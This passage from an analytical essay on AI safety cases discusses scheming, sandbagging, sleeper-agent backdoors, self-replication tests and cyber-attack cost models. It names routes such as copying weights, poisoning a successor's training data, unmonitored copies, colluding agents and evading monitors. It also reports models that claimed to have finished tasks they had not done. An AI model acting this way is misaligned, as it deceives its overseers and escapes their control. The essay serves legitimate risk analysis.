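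3. They run the tasks and turn the results of each into a probability that the model can do it.
4. They combine these into one probability that the model has the capability at the top of the graph.

Testers seldom draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities, which makes it hard for an outsider to see how they got from the scores to the conclusion.

With invented numbers, the last step could work like this for scheming reasoning. Suppose the tests suggest a probability of 0.4 that the model can recognise an overseer with opposing goals. They also suggest probabilities of 0.02 that it can respond by playing along, 0.03 by evading or disempowering the overseers, and 0.05 by changing their goals. The probability that the model can manage at least one response is at most the sum of these three, 0.10. Scheming reasoning requires both recognition and a response, so its probability is at most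 the smaller of 0.4 and 0.10, which is 0.10.

Multiplying 0.4 by 0.10 to get a lower figure of 0.04 would assume that the two are independent. They probably aren't, because a model that reasons well about other people's aims is likely to be better at both. Even 0.04 is 40 times the 0.001 that would have been low enough to settle the question.

Failing every task does not reduce the probability to zero either. Testers can break a task that is too hard into smaller steps and use those to estimate how far the model is from success, although Balesni and colleagues note that this method has critics.

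The advantage of a single shared capability is that the graph is small. Any inability argument depends on the tests covering every capability in the graph, or on failure at the tested ones reliably predicting failure at the rest. Meeting this condition takes much less work when the graph has a handful of branches than when it has dozens. The graph must still be complete and the measurements accurate, and there is no agreed way to check that the graph is complete.

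Accurate measurement is especially hard when the capability being tested is scheming. If a model does poorly on a chemistry test, a developer could answer the worry that it is failing on purpose by showing that it cannot scheme. Balesni and colleagues suggest this approach, but add that it does not work when the test measures an ability that deliberate failure requires. A low score on a test of scheming reasoning might mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability and is using it to fail on purpose. The test cannot rule out the second explanation without assuming that the model cannot scheme, which is what it was meant to show.

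They also propose other solutions. One is to train the model on demonstrations, as Clymer and colleagues also recommend, which should make it hard for the model to keep pretending. The demonstrations have to suit the model, though. If a model solves physics problems best by running simulations and the demonstrations all show exact derivations, the training will make it look less capable than it is. Testers can also evaluate a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and investigate if a larger one unexpectedly does worse than a smaller one.

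How close the probability can get to zero therefore depends heavily on how much the testers trust the test. Suppose a model fails every task, but the testers think there is a 5% chance that the tests misled them, and that in half of those cases the model can scheme. The probability that it can scheme is then about 2.5%, or 25 times the target. Lower scores cannot reduce it because the scores are already zero.

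Besides test scores, knowledge of how a model was built can show that it lacks a capability. Balesni and colleagues note that anyone who knows GPT-2's design and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio. But GPT-2 has no audio input, and it is hard to see what comparable fact about a modern language model would show that it cannot reason about its overseers.

### Harm without the shared capability

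However good the tests are, the argument also depends on the assumption that a system without scheming reasoning will not cause the outcomes on the list. Balesni and colleagues state this assumption and give a counterexample. A malicious person or another AI system could fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to carry out a plan that it could not have devised itself. Balesni and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to act as a "sleeper agent" that inserts security flaws into code under certain conditions.

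The counterexample works because scheming reasoning combines devising a plan with carrying it out, and a person can supply the plan. The attacker who learned a missing skill at work poses the same problem. Scheming reasoning may well be necessary for a system to turn against its developers unaided, but flawed code in a power grid does the same damage if a person had the idea.

Balesni and colleagues do not count sleeper agents as scheming, so their product remains correct for the harm it describes. A developer who wants to know the total risk has to add a term for the same harm coming from a system that cannot scheme:

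$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm from scheming}) + P(\text{same harm without scheming})$$

The added term plays the same role as the unlisted-route risk discussed earlier, and no test of scheming reasoning can reduce it. Balesni and colleagues accept that a comprehensive safety case should address it. They suggest arguing that strict security kept anyone from tampering with the training data, that the model could not cause the harm even after fine-tuning on tampered data, or that control measures would catch the behaviour when the model is in use.

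None of these follows from the test of the shared capability. Data security is a fact about the company, and control measures are safeguards. Showing that the model could not do the damage even after fine-tuning is an inability argument, but it requires testing the individual harms, which testing the shared capability was meant to avoid.

The size of this gap depends on who can access the model. If the developer keeps the weights (the model's learned numbers) on guarded servers, tampering requires an insider, an intruder, or a corrupted source of training data. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can fine-tune the model, and its inability to scheme unaided is weak evidence of what it will do afterward.

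### Self-replication and its four requirements

Self-replication, in which a model sets up working copies of itself on other computers, is a useful comparison because testers have published results on it over several years. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues grouped it with acquiring resources and adapting to new challenges as "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Balesni and colleagues cite that work as an example of the four-step procedure.

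*RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, uses a modified form of fault tree analysis to divide replication into four required capabilities. AISI ran the tasks in a closed environment and simulated outside services where possible.

| Capability | What the model must do | What AISI found in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a copy of its own weights out of a controlled environment | Struggled against more realistic defences |
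| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Best at this, but failed a simulated identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new machines | Struggled |
| Persistence | Keep access to those machines for a long time | Struggled |

Since replication needs all four, an analyst can rest the argument on whichever is most clearly missing. AISI reasons that, if replication works as it describes, a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, and that this can support an inability argument. It does not claim that a model that passes every component task could replicate.

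According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions, because even the best models struggled with the later stages, replicating onto compute and persisting. AISI added that its tasks are simplified, and that a model in the real world would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

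For an inability argument, the score on the weakest capability matters most, and the overall success rate can hide it because it is an average. Suppose one model scores 100% on two of the four capabilities and 20% on the other two, while a second model scores 60% on all four. Both average 60%, but only the first has serious weaknesses. The average may also rise while the lowest score stays the same.

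Some of the failures may also make models look less capable than they are. AISI saw models end their attempts early, claim to have finished tasks they had not started, or refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. A model that refuses may still have the capability, and a different instruction or some fine-tuning might get it to continue.

The identity check has a different weakness. A model must still obtain resources, but the check covers only one way of doing so. Models failed it completely, and AISI thought this would be a significant barrier to using ordinary financial services without human help. But a model needs to pass the check only if it pays for its computers in a way that requires one. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes 2026 tests by Palisade Research, a security research lab, in which agents broke into other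 computers instead, which requires no bank account.

Palisade tested the whole process of replication, in which an agent had to find a way into a remote machine, install the necessary software, copy model weights across and start a working replica. Within a year the success rate of the leading models rose from 6% to 81%. This is evidence that models have improved at replicating onto compute, one of the two capabilities on which AISI had based its judgement. It is weaker evidence about obtaining weights, because commercial models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights and instead installed those of Qwen, a freely available model.

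The experiment also made persistence easy. The target machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, pointed out that the researchers had planted the flaws. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network with each new break-in would almost certainly get the model detected.

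O'Reilly's objection is a good one, but it changes the nature of the argument. An inability argument is supposed to hold without safeguards. If the remaining obstacle is that network administrators would notice, the claim depends on how well other people guard their computers, which a developer cannot establish by testing its model.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* makes clear that RepliBench tests only whether a model can replicate, so even a perfect score would not show whether it would try to replicate unprompted. An inability argument needs only a low enough score on the weakest capability. If the score is too high, the argument has to turn to what the model is inclined to do.

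### What developers claim in late 2026

It is unclear whether developers still claim, in late 2026, that their own most capable models cannot scheme or cannot replicate. In October, Anthropic publicly warned that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves across gadgets such as smart televisions and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

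In Anthropic's own tests, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (a modest size by current standards) could replicate but struggled to complete the entire process, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). This is still a kind of inability claim, though Anthropic expects it to stop being true soon. It concerns small models and does not settle what Anthropic would say about its largest ones. The finding also weakens O'Reilly's objection, since a smaller model is a smaller file to move and few households monitor an oven as closely as a company monitors its network.

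The claim that AI systems cannot scheme was already close to failing in 2024, when Balesni and colleagues wrote that the leading systems were on the verge of acquiring the necessary reasoning. Once the probability that a system can scheme approaches 1, it no longer lowers the product of the probabilities, and a developer has to rely on the system's goals or on control measures. Control measures depend partly on monitoring, and AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

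## The case for treating bottlenecks as costs rather than barriers

Claims that a model cannot do something tend to become false as models improve. Analysts who have broken the routes to a harm into steps can also estimate how much a model lowers the cost of each step or raises the chance of completing it. They can then work out how much more harm to expect without relying on such claims, but this never proves that a harm is impossible.

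Treating bottlenecks as costs suits cyberattacks because attackers can pay to get past many of the steps. An attacker who wants a company's data but can't break into its network may be able to buy login details from initial access brokers, criminals who specialise in stealing and selling them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including ones by these brokers and ones by attackers who buy stolen credentials. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, describes skilled labour as the main constraint on the number of attacks so far, and argues that AI is removing it. Skilled labour was a bottleneck only in the loose sense that attacks happened anyway but would have been more common if experts had been cheaper.

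*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from a Google DeepMind team, develops this view in the most detail. It argues that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. For example, an expert can take months to find a previously unknown flaw. If AI does part of the search, others can afford attacks that only well-funded groups could before. The paper proposes tracking this change the way statisticians track inflation, by following the price of a "basket" of typical attacks.

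### The seven stages of an attack

The basket consists of attack chains. The defence company Lockheed Martin devised the standard version, which has seven stages:

1. **Reconnaissance:** the attacker studies the target, for example by finding out what software a company runs and who works there.
2. **Weaponization:** the attacker prepares the malicious code or file.
3. **Delivery:** the attacker gets it to the target, often by email.
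4. **Exploitation:** the code takes advantage of a flaw in the software or a mistake by a person.
5. **Installation:** the attacker gains a lasting foothold.
6. **Command and control:** the attacker opens a hidden connection for sending instructions.
7. **Actions on objectives:** the attacker does what they came to do, such as stealing data or shutting down a system.

Defenders treat the chain as a series of ANDs, because stopping an attack at any stage stops all of it. But a model that is useless at one stage may still help somebody complete an attack, because attackers can usually achieve the purpose of a stage in several ways, so there is an OR inside each stage. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, lists 14 "tactics", or purposes, with the known techniques for each. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers may also use the tactics in a different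 order, repeat some and leave others out. Somebody who logs in with a bought password may not need to exploit any software flaw. The chain therefore describes how attacks usually go, but an inability argument needs a step that every attack requires.

The attack chain remains a convenient way to organise evidence about what AI adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a chain adapted from the Google DeepMind study and states that AI systems can now support attackers at several of its steps.

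### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued from over 20 countries. In many of them, people made mundane requests, such as asking about published flaws, looking up an organisation's staff, adding encryption to existing malware, or making fraudulent business emails more persuasive. The records are better evidence of where attackers hoped AI would help than of how much it did.

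Drawing also on other databases of incidents, the team chose seven typical chains:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which makes a service unavailable, for instance by flooding it with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that are not yet publicly known
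- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious scripts in web pages

They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

To find bottlenecks, they then studied detailed reconstructions of past breaches from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks. These included Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, and the WannaCry ransomware. Each expert took two cases and estimated, stage by stage, the working days and direct expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. Seven cases had two estimators. The other six had one, plus a second expert who commented anonymously. The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that makes up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

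| Stage | Cases where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

No stage was a bottleneck in every attack. Weaponization was a bottleneck most often, but an analyst who tested only that stage would have missed the bottleneck in four of the attacks.

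The shares also limit how much an attacker can save from help with a single stage. If a model made weaponization free and changed nothing else, an attack with these average shares would cost 36% less. Free installation would save 3%. This comparison helps defenders decide where to spend money, and a list of capabilities that a model has or lacks cannot provide it. Security researchers have begun to judge defences in the same terms. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) argues that defenders, given their limited resources, should evaluate methods of deceiving intruders partly by the cost they impose on the attacker.

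But the 10% rule measures a stage's cost relative to the rest of the same attack. With seven stages, at least one must account for a seventh or more of the total, so every attack has a bottleneck, however easy it is. The estimates also describe somebody who can already do the work. A stage that takes 5% of a Google expert's time might be impossible for a beginner, yet it would not count as a bottleneck in the survey. The averages can also depend heavily on a single attack. The actions on objectives stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

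Making one route to a harm cheaper may not lower the price of causing the harm, because attackers can take the cheapest route, as with Schneier's safe. Suppose one route to a company's data costs $100,000 and another costs $60,000. A model that cuts the first to $64,000 saves nothing for an attacker who can use either, but one that cuts it to $50,000 saves that attacker $10,000.

### Fifty private challenges

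Rodriguez and colleagues measured what AI could do about the bottlenecks by testing an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges from a library kept by Pattern Labs, a company that builds such tests. The challenges covered finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection, and attacking simulated networks. They were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, as in the tests that Goemans and colleagues proposed. It worked without human help and could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

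| Difficulty | What it meant | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Checks that the model can follow basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Practitioners with limited experience can solve it | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Requires several steps, such as combining exploits | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Challenging even for experienced practitioners | 1 of 12 |

The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved 40% of those in operational security, which means avoiding detection and identification, and 30% of those in malware development, but only 11% in gathering information and 6.25% in exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages are consistent with 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50.

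From this, the team judged that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". They thought AI at the time mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

The pattern of scores partly supports the judgement. The model failed 35 of the 40 medium and hard challenges. Its best skill, operational security, matters mostly for installation and for command and control, the two cheapest stages in the expert survey. It did worst at vulnerability exploitation, which includes developing exploits, and the experts expected most of the money to be spent on preparing an attack.

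Other features of the experiment make the judgement less secure. Rodriguez and colleagues did not say what score would have led them to the opposite conclusion, so it is unclear how many hard challenges a model would have to solve to count as a breakthrough. The samples were also small. If the 16 exploitation challenges are a random sample of such tasks, one success is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 30%.

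The model also worked alone. Its common mistakes included simple syntax errors, such as invented options for a command, and repeatedly trying minor variations on a failed idea. A person with modest skills could correct the syntax errors and interrupt the repetition. More attempts or better tools might also have helped, although the team tried two setups for running the model. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the model can do alone than of what an attacker could do with it.

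The largest gap is that the experiment did not measure the savings the argument depends on. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed to measure how long a task takes with and without AI, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task on many targets, and to combine such measures into a "cost differential score". But they mainly reported success rates, which are an unreliable guide to savings. A model that completes nine tenths of a challenge and then fails because of a typing error scores zero, though it might have saved a skilled attacker days of work. The conclusion that AI mainly adds speed and scale is plausible, but the experiment measured neither.

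The conclusion is also about one model in early 2025. Murray and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, solved about 20% of Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 later solved close to 60%. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) described autonomous agents that carry out multi-stage attacks faster than any human team.

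### From steps to expected harm

A developer can know that a model makes weaponization easier without knowing how many more attacks will succeed. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have tried to estimate this. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that companies too often treat test scores as estimates of risk, when they are inputs to those estimates. They define risk modelling as laying out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, then estimating how likely and severe the harm is.

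Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into a procedure. They describe each step by its probability of success rather than its cost, because a probability can always be defined explicitly and because measuring cost means converting time, money and knowledge into a single unit. They accept that purely cost-based models may give a simpler idea of uplift, and they use cost when estimating how many attacks people will attempt.

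For one route, the calculation is

$$\text{expected yearly harm} = N \times a \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D$$

where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* is how many attempts each makes in a year, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. Each *p* is the probability of completing a step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Because the probabilities are conditional, multiplying them is valid even when the steps are related, as long as the estimates themselves are right.

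*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses a scenario with three such steps. Here is an invented example with the same structure, in which criminals lock small companies' files and demand a ransom.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
| Probability of getting in | 0.2 | 0.3 |
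| Probability of taking control, once in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of locking the files, once in control | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $45 million |

Without AI, 2,000 attempts succeed 5% of the time, resulting in 100 successful attacks. With AI, 3,000 attempts succeed 7.5% of the time, resulting in 225. The harm more than doubles, although the number of attempts and the success rate each rise by only half. The criminals can't do anything they couldn't do before, so a tester looking for a newly unlocked capability would find none.

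An inability argument is the special case in which one of the probabilities is zero, which makes the whole product zero. A low probability doesn't have that effect. Suppose beginners who get in have a 0.01 chance of taking control, and a model raises it to 0.1. A tester could truthfully report that beginners usually fail at this step even with the model's help, but ten times as many of their attacks will succeed.

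When there are several routes, Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one succeeds. If an attacker can try two independent routes with success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, that chance is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or about 0.07. Such formulas normally include a "leak" term for unmodelled causes, which corresponds to the unlisted-route risk *r*. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity.

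The multiplication also assumes that every step is strictly necessary, meaning that an attack fails if any one step fails. Murray and colleagues include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, and they acknowledge that this is an approximation. It leaves out tactics that improve an attacker's chances without being essential.

The assumption is more reasonable if the steps are broad. A remote attack on a network almost always requires the attacker to get in somehow, but it does not require a convincing phishing email. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but, as the methodology paper explains, they commit the analyst to particular methods and so miss others. An expert who estimates a broad step can allow for methods that nobody has written down, although the estimate then depends more on the expert's judgement and less on what a tester has measured. Even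 careful multiplication can give a different result from a test of the whole attack. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the two methods gave 0.084 and 0.60 for the same quantity.

### What the nine models showed

The nine scenarios in Murray and colleagues range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. For the scenario of ransomware against small companies, nine security experts estimated each factor, discussed their answers and then estimated again. They also estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given test task but nothing harder, and repeated this for increasingly difficult tasks. This took so long that for the other eight scenarios the team simulated the experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

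In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI at the time increased expected harm. Depending on the scenario, the increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success or greater damage. Low-skilled attackers did not consistently gain more than skilled ones. Most of the estimates came from simulated experts, so this is weak evidence against the idea that developers can learn enough by testing beginners.

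In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts said this was because the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the team found that at least part of the apparent reduction came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates had, which lowered the averages.

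### Subjective numbers and the need for a threshold

Defenders of inability arguments can reply that all these numbers are guesses, and that somebody still has to decide how much extra harm is too much. On this view, the cost approach adds steps but produces a threshold that is no better justified.

There is good evidence for the first half of the reply. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that estimating attackers' costs is subjective. In Murray and colleagues, human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times larger than simulated experts did for the same scenario. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure one third as high. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. For a similar reason, Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on unacceptable risk.

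Inability arguments contain the same guesses, but less visibly. Someone has to decide that apprentices are the right comparison, that 40% on a set of challenges marks their level, and that the challenges resemble real attacks. When these judgements appear as separate numbers, people can see which ones they disagree about. Murray and colleagues found that their experts differed much more over the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than over the probability of completing each step. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Still, it suggests that refining the probabilities alone, where capability tests help most, would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

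Numerical forecasts can also be proved wrong, unlike claims that AI will "significantly" increase harm. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues gives the example of a forecast that AI will increase damage tenfold. If yearly losses then stay flat, the model needs revising. One of their ransomware models predicts that attacks will increase enough for security firms to notice once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a set of tasks built from real software flaws. Such a forecast will be hard to check because AI, defences and criminal habits all change at once. Murray and colleagues also tested an expert reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but he was evidently not approving whatever he received.

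The cost approach still needs a threshold, as its advocates accept, but they argue that it is better to debate a threshold for harm than one for test scores. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. People can have an opinion on that figure without knowing how a plane works, which is hardly true of a score on hacking challenges. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should do the modelling, independent experts should audit it, and regulators should compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* also recommends using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to help set thresholds for cyber risk.

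This answer works much better for common crimes than for unprecedented ones. Ransomware attacks happen often enough to provide a baseline and to expose a bad forecast. But if nobody has ever attempted an attack, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and multiplying them by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers targeting the control systems of a uranium processing plant. An analyst would have to choose the number of future attempts with almost no evidence. Experts who estimate an average may also fail to allow properly for rare but enormous losses. These are the cases in which a developer would most like to show that the attack is impossible.

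Touzet and colleagues compared five other industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them combine firm guarantees against events the industry considers unacceptable with probability estimates for everything else. They think AI needs both too, but that developers cannot yet offer strong guarantees about their systems, because a model's inner workings come from training and are not designed part by part.

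## The case that no list of routes can be shown complete

Inability arguments and cost models both work from a list of routes that somebody has already thought of. Both therefore rely on the completeness assumption, which is that the list leaves out nothing that matters. Critics object that nobody knows how to show that this assumption holds.

Some of the people who build these arguments raise the objection themselves. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni and colleagues say any inability argument needs a capability graph that includes every capability that could let a system cause harm in the setting in question. They consider this hard to check because there are so many potentially harmful capabilities, and because more advanced systems may acquire some that nobody considered. They recommend investing heavily in threat modelling (working out who or what might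 cause harm, and how), involving a varied group of experts, and updating the graph as research advances, but add that there is "no agreed upon procedure" for making sure that threat modelling is complete. Goemans and colleagues, who see this uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases, attribute it to the opacity of AI systems and the very wide range of things they can do.

An inability argument makes a claim about every route, but testing can support it only for the routes on the list. A single overlooked route would refute the claim, no matter how many searches had failed to find one. Physics determines the possible routes to a nuclear bomb, and engineers can work from the drawings of a machine, but there is no comparable basis for listing everything a person might do with a capable AI system. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a better model gives attackers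 more methods and can help them look for new ones.

The objection does not show that any particular list has a gap, or refute the weaker claim that unlisted routes are improbable. If many competent people have looked hard for another route and found none, that is evidence that none exists. The dispute is about how strong this evidence is, and whether it can ever be strong enough to rule out harms that would kill thousands of people.

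### How routes go missing

Sometimes a new use of a technology creates a new route. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a model that writes or edits training data for its successor could poison that data so that the successor pursues a goal the older model chose. Ten years ago, a security analyst listing ways to sabotage a software company would have had no reason to include this, because companies did not yet use models to produce training data for other models.

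In other cases analysts know the method but treat one of its steps as necessary when there is a substitute. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model starts an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's own systems, and points out that the copy could be a program with privileged access to the service that already runs the model. Such a copy would not need chips of its own. An analyst might assume that it would, because running a large model takes expensive chips, and so rely on staff to notice unexpected use of them.

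A route may also be open only to people or tools acting together. Suppose a company uses two AI agents. One can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and the other can send emails but cannot read the records. If each were tested alone, neither could leak customer data, but the two could leak it together if they can exchange messages.

Lastly, the analysts may have left out the harm itself. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In their critique *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety and legal researchers at the University of York, point out that some definitions of this kind leave out harms such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm.

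Some of these gaps are easier to search for than others. An analyst can check known steps for substitutes and pairs of known tools for combinations, but has no comparable starting point for finding a new method or an unlisted harm.

### Capability graphs and "needs both"

Combinations of capabilities cause a further problem, because the simplest kind of capability graph cannot represent them. In such a graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to obtain the second. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this limitation with an example of three capabilities.

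The two agents above illustrate the proof. Let R be the ability to read the records, S the ability to send emails, and L the ability to leak the records, which requires both R and S. An arrow from R to L would mean that an agent can leak the records without being able to send emails, and an arrow from S to L would mean that an agent can leak them without being able to read them. Both are false, so the graph must contain no path from R to L or from S to L. But any path to L from the abilities of an agent with both R and S would have to start at one of them, so the graph wrongly implies that this agent cannot leak the records either. No graph of this kind is therefore correct for an agent with only R, an agent with only S, and an agent with both.

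Two agents can therefore each be safe alone but unsafe together, so checking them separately doesn't guarantee that the pair is safe. Spera replaces the arrows with rules that can have several conditions, such as "R and S together give L". A computer starts with the agents' capabilities, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the resulting capabilities, and repeats until nothing new appears. If L is not in the final set, the agents cannot reach it under those rules. The calculation is fast even for large sets of rules.

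Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and that one can also repair a simple graph by adding points that stand for "and". Schneier's attack trees had ANDs in 1999. The result is most useful as a warning about diagrams. If two arrows lead to the same capability in a graph like the one Balesni and colleagues describe, a reader cannot tell from the drawing whether that capability requires both of the earlier ones or only one. This determines whether a developer making an inability argument has to show that the model lacks one of them or both.

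Spera also tried to measure how common such combinations are. Of 900 records of AI agents doing tasks with several tools, taken from two public collections, 42.6% included at least one step that needed several earlier results together. The figure is provisional because an automatic rule identified the combinations in the larger collection, where people checked only a tenth of the records, and because Spera had not yet repeated the study on other collections as he planned. The study suggests that combinations are common when agents use tools, but the records cover ordinary tasks, so it doesn't measure how often a combination is dangerous.

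The method takes the list of capabilities and rules as given. If nobody has written down that R and S together give L, the calculation will clear the two agents, even though it has applied its rules correctly. It finds every consequence of the listed rules, which is valuable when there are hundreds of tools and too many combinations to check by hand. But it cannot find a missing rule, so it does not help with new methods or unlisted harms.

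### Watching for novel attacks after release

Goemans and colleagues can answer the completeness objection with their template, which divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Every attack is one or the other, so no evidence is needed to show that the two categories cover all possible attacks. But they do so only because "novel" means everything the analysts have not described, so all the uncertainty about unlisted routes remains in that category.

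Goemans and colleagues think it may be impossible to foresee novel attacks, so instead of testing for them, they require three kinds of evidence about what the developer will do after release. First, the developer must show that it will monitor how people use the system and follow the wider threat landscape, with help from specialist firms, governments and industry groups that share intelligence about attacks. Second, it must have a written procedure for revising the safety case when a new threat appears, to check that the system is still safe enough. Third, it must have a procedure for taking the system offline promptly in an emergency.

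This is a sensible plan, but Feakins and colleagues object to the way it appears in the safety case. The template attaches the evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two. The omission matters because the evidence shows that the developer would notice an attack and respond, but the claim follows only if the developer would do so before the harm became unacceptable.

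Goemans and colleagues name this as a defeater, since harm could occur faster than the monitors can notice it and respond. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of harm. Suppose criminals use a model for a new kind of fraud that costs victims $1 million a day. If the developer takes ten days to notice and five more to withdraw the model, the victims lose $15 million, and a developer who works twice as fast halves the loss. Now suppose a new kind of attack shuts down a country's power grid in a single event. The first clear evidence is the blackout, and withdrawing the model quickly can only prevent a second one. So monitoring works better against harms that build up gradually than against sudden catastrophes, which are the main reason to want an inability argument.

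The response fails altogether if the developer has published the model's weights, because other people will still have copies. Goemans and colleagues accept this and say a safety case for such a system may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling. But they added the branch for novel attacks because such foresight may be impossible.

Their other defeater is that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or take it off the market. Goemans and colleagues say only that a full safety case should explain how to mitigate this. Early evidence of a novel attack will probably be ambiguous, perhaps one strange incident that might have another explanation. By then customers may depend on the model, and the company deciding whether to withdraw it would lose the revenue. If the company has promised to act on evidence that the safety case is failing, it still judges what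 counts as evidence.

Setting specific conditions in advance would make this harder to evade. Anthropic lists the claims on which its assessment of sabotage risk depends, with examples of circumstances that would undermine each one. One example is a new model scoring above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can do harmful side tasks without a monitor noticing. Another is using a new model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. These conditions are much easier to check than "evidence that the safety case is failing", but meeting one would cast doubt on the report without obliging Anthropic to withdraw a model.

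Conditions written in advance also tend to follow the list of known routes. In Anthropic's table, one warning sign is that a model that has passed an audit takes an unexpected and seriously misaligned action that could substantially raise the risk from one of the pathways in the report. Read literally, this would not cover an equally alarming action that pointed to a different pathway. Anthropic would presumably still respond to such an action, but its written conditions would not require it to.

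An inability argument is supposed to work without safeguards, but monitoring, revising and withdrawing are all safeguards. Goemans and colleagues call their template an inability argument, but it is one only for conventional attacks, because it relies on these safeguards for everything else.

### Structured hazard analysis

Safety engineers might reply that there are better ways to find hazards than waiting for them to appear. Goemans and colleagues mention two methods, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), that developers could use as evidence that their breakdown of risks is adequate. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers should adapt both to advanced AI because published risk scenarios are not yet comprehensive. Most cover one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, and most leave out part of the chain between the source of danger and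 the harm.

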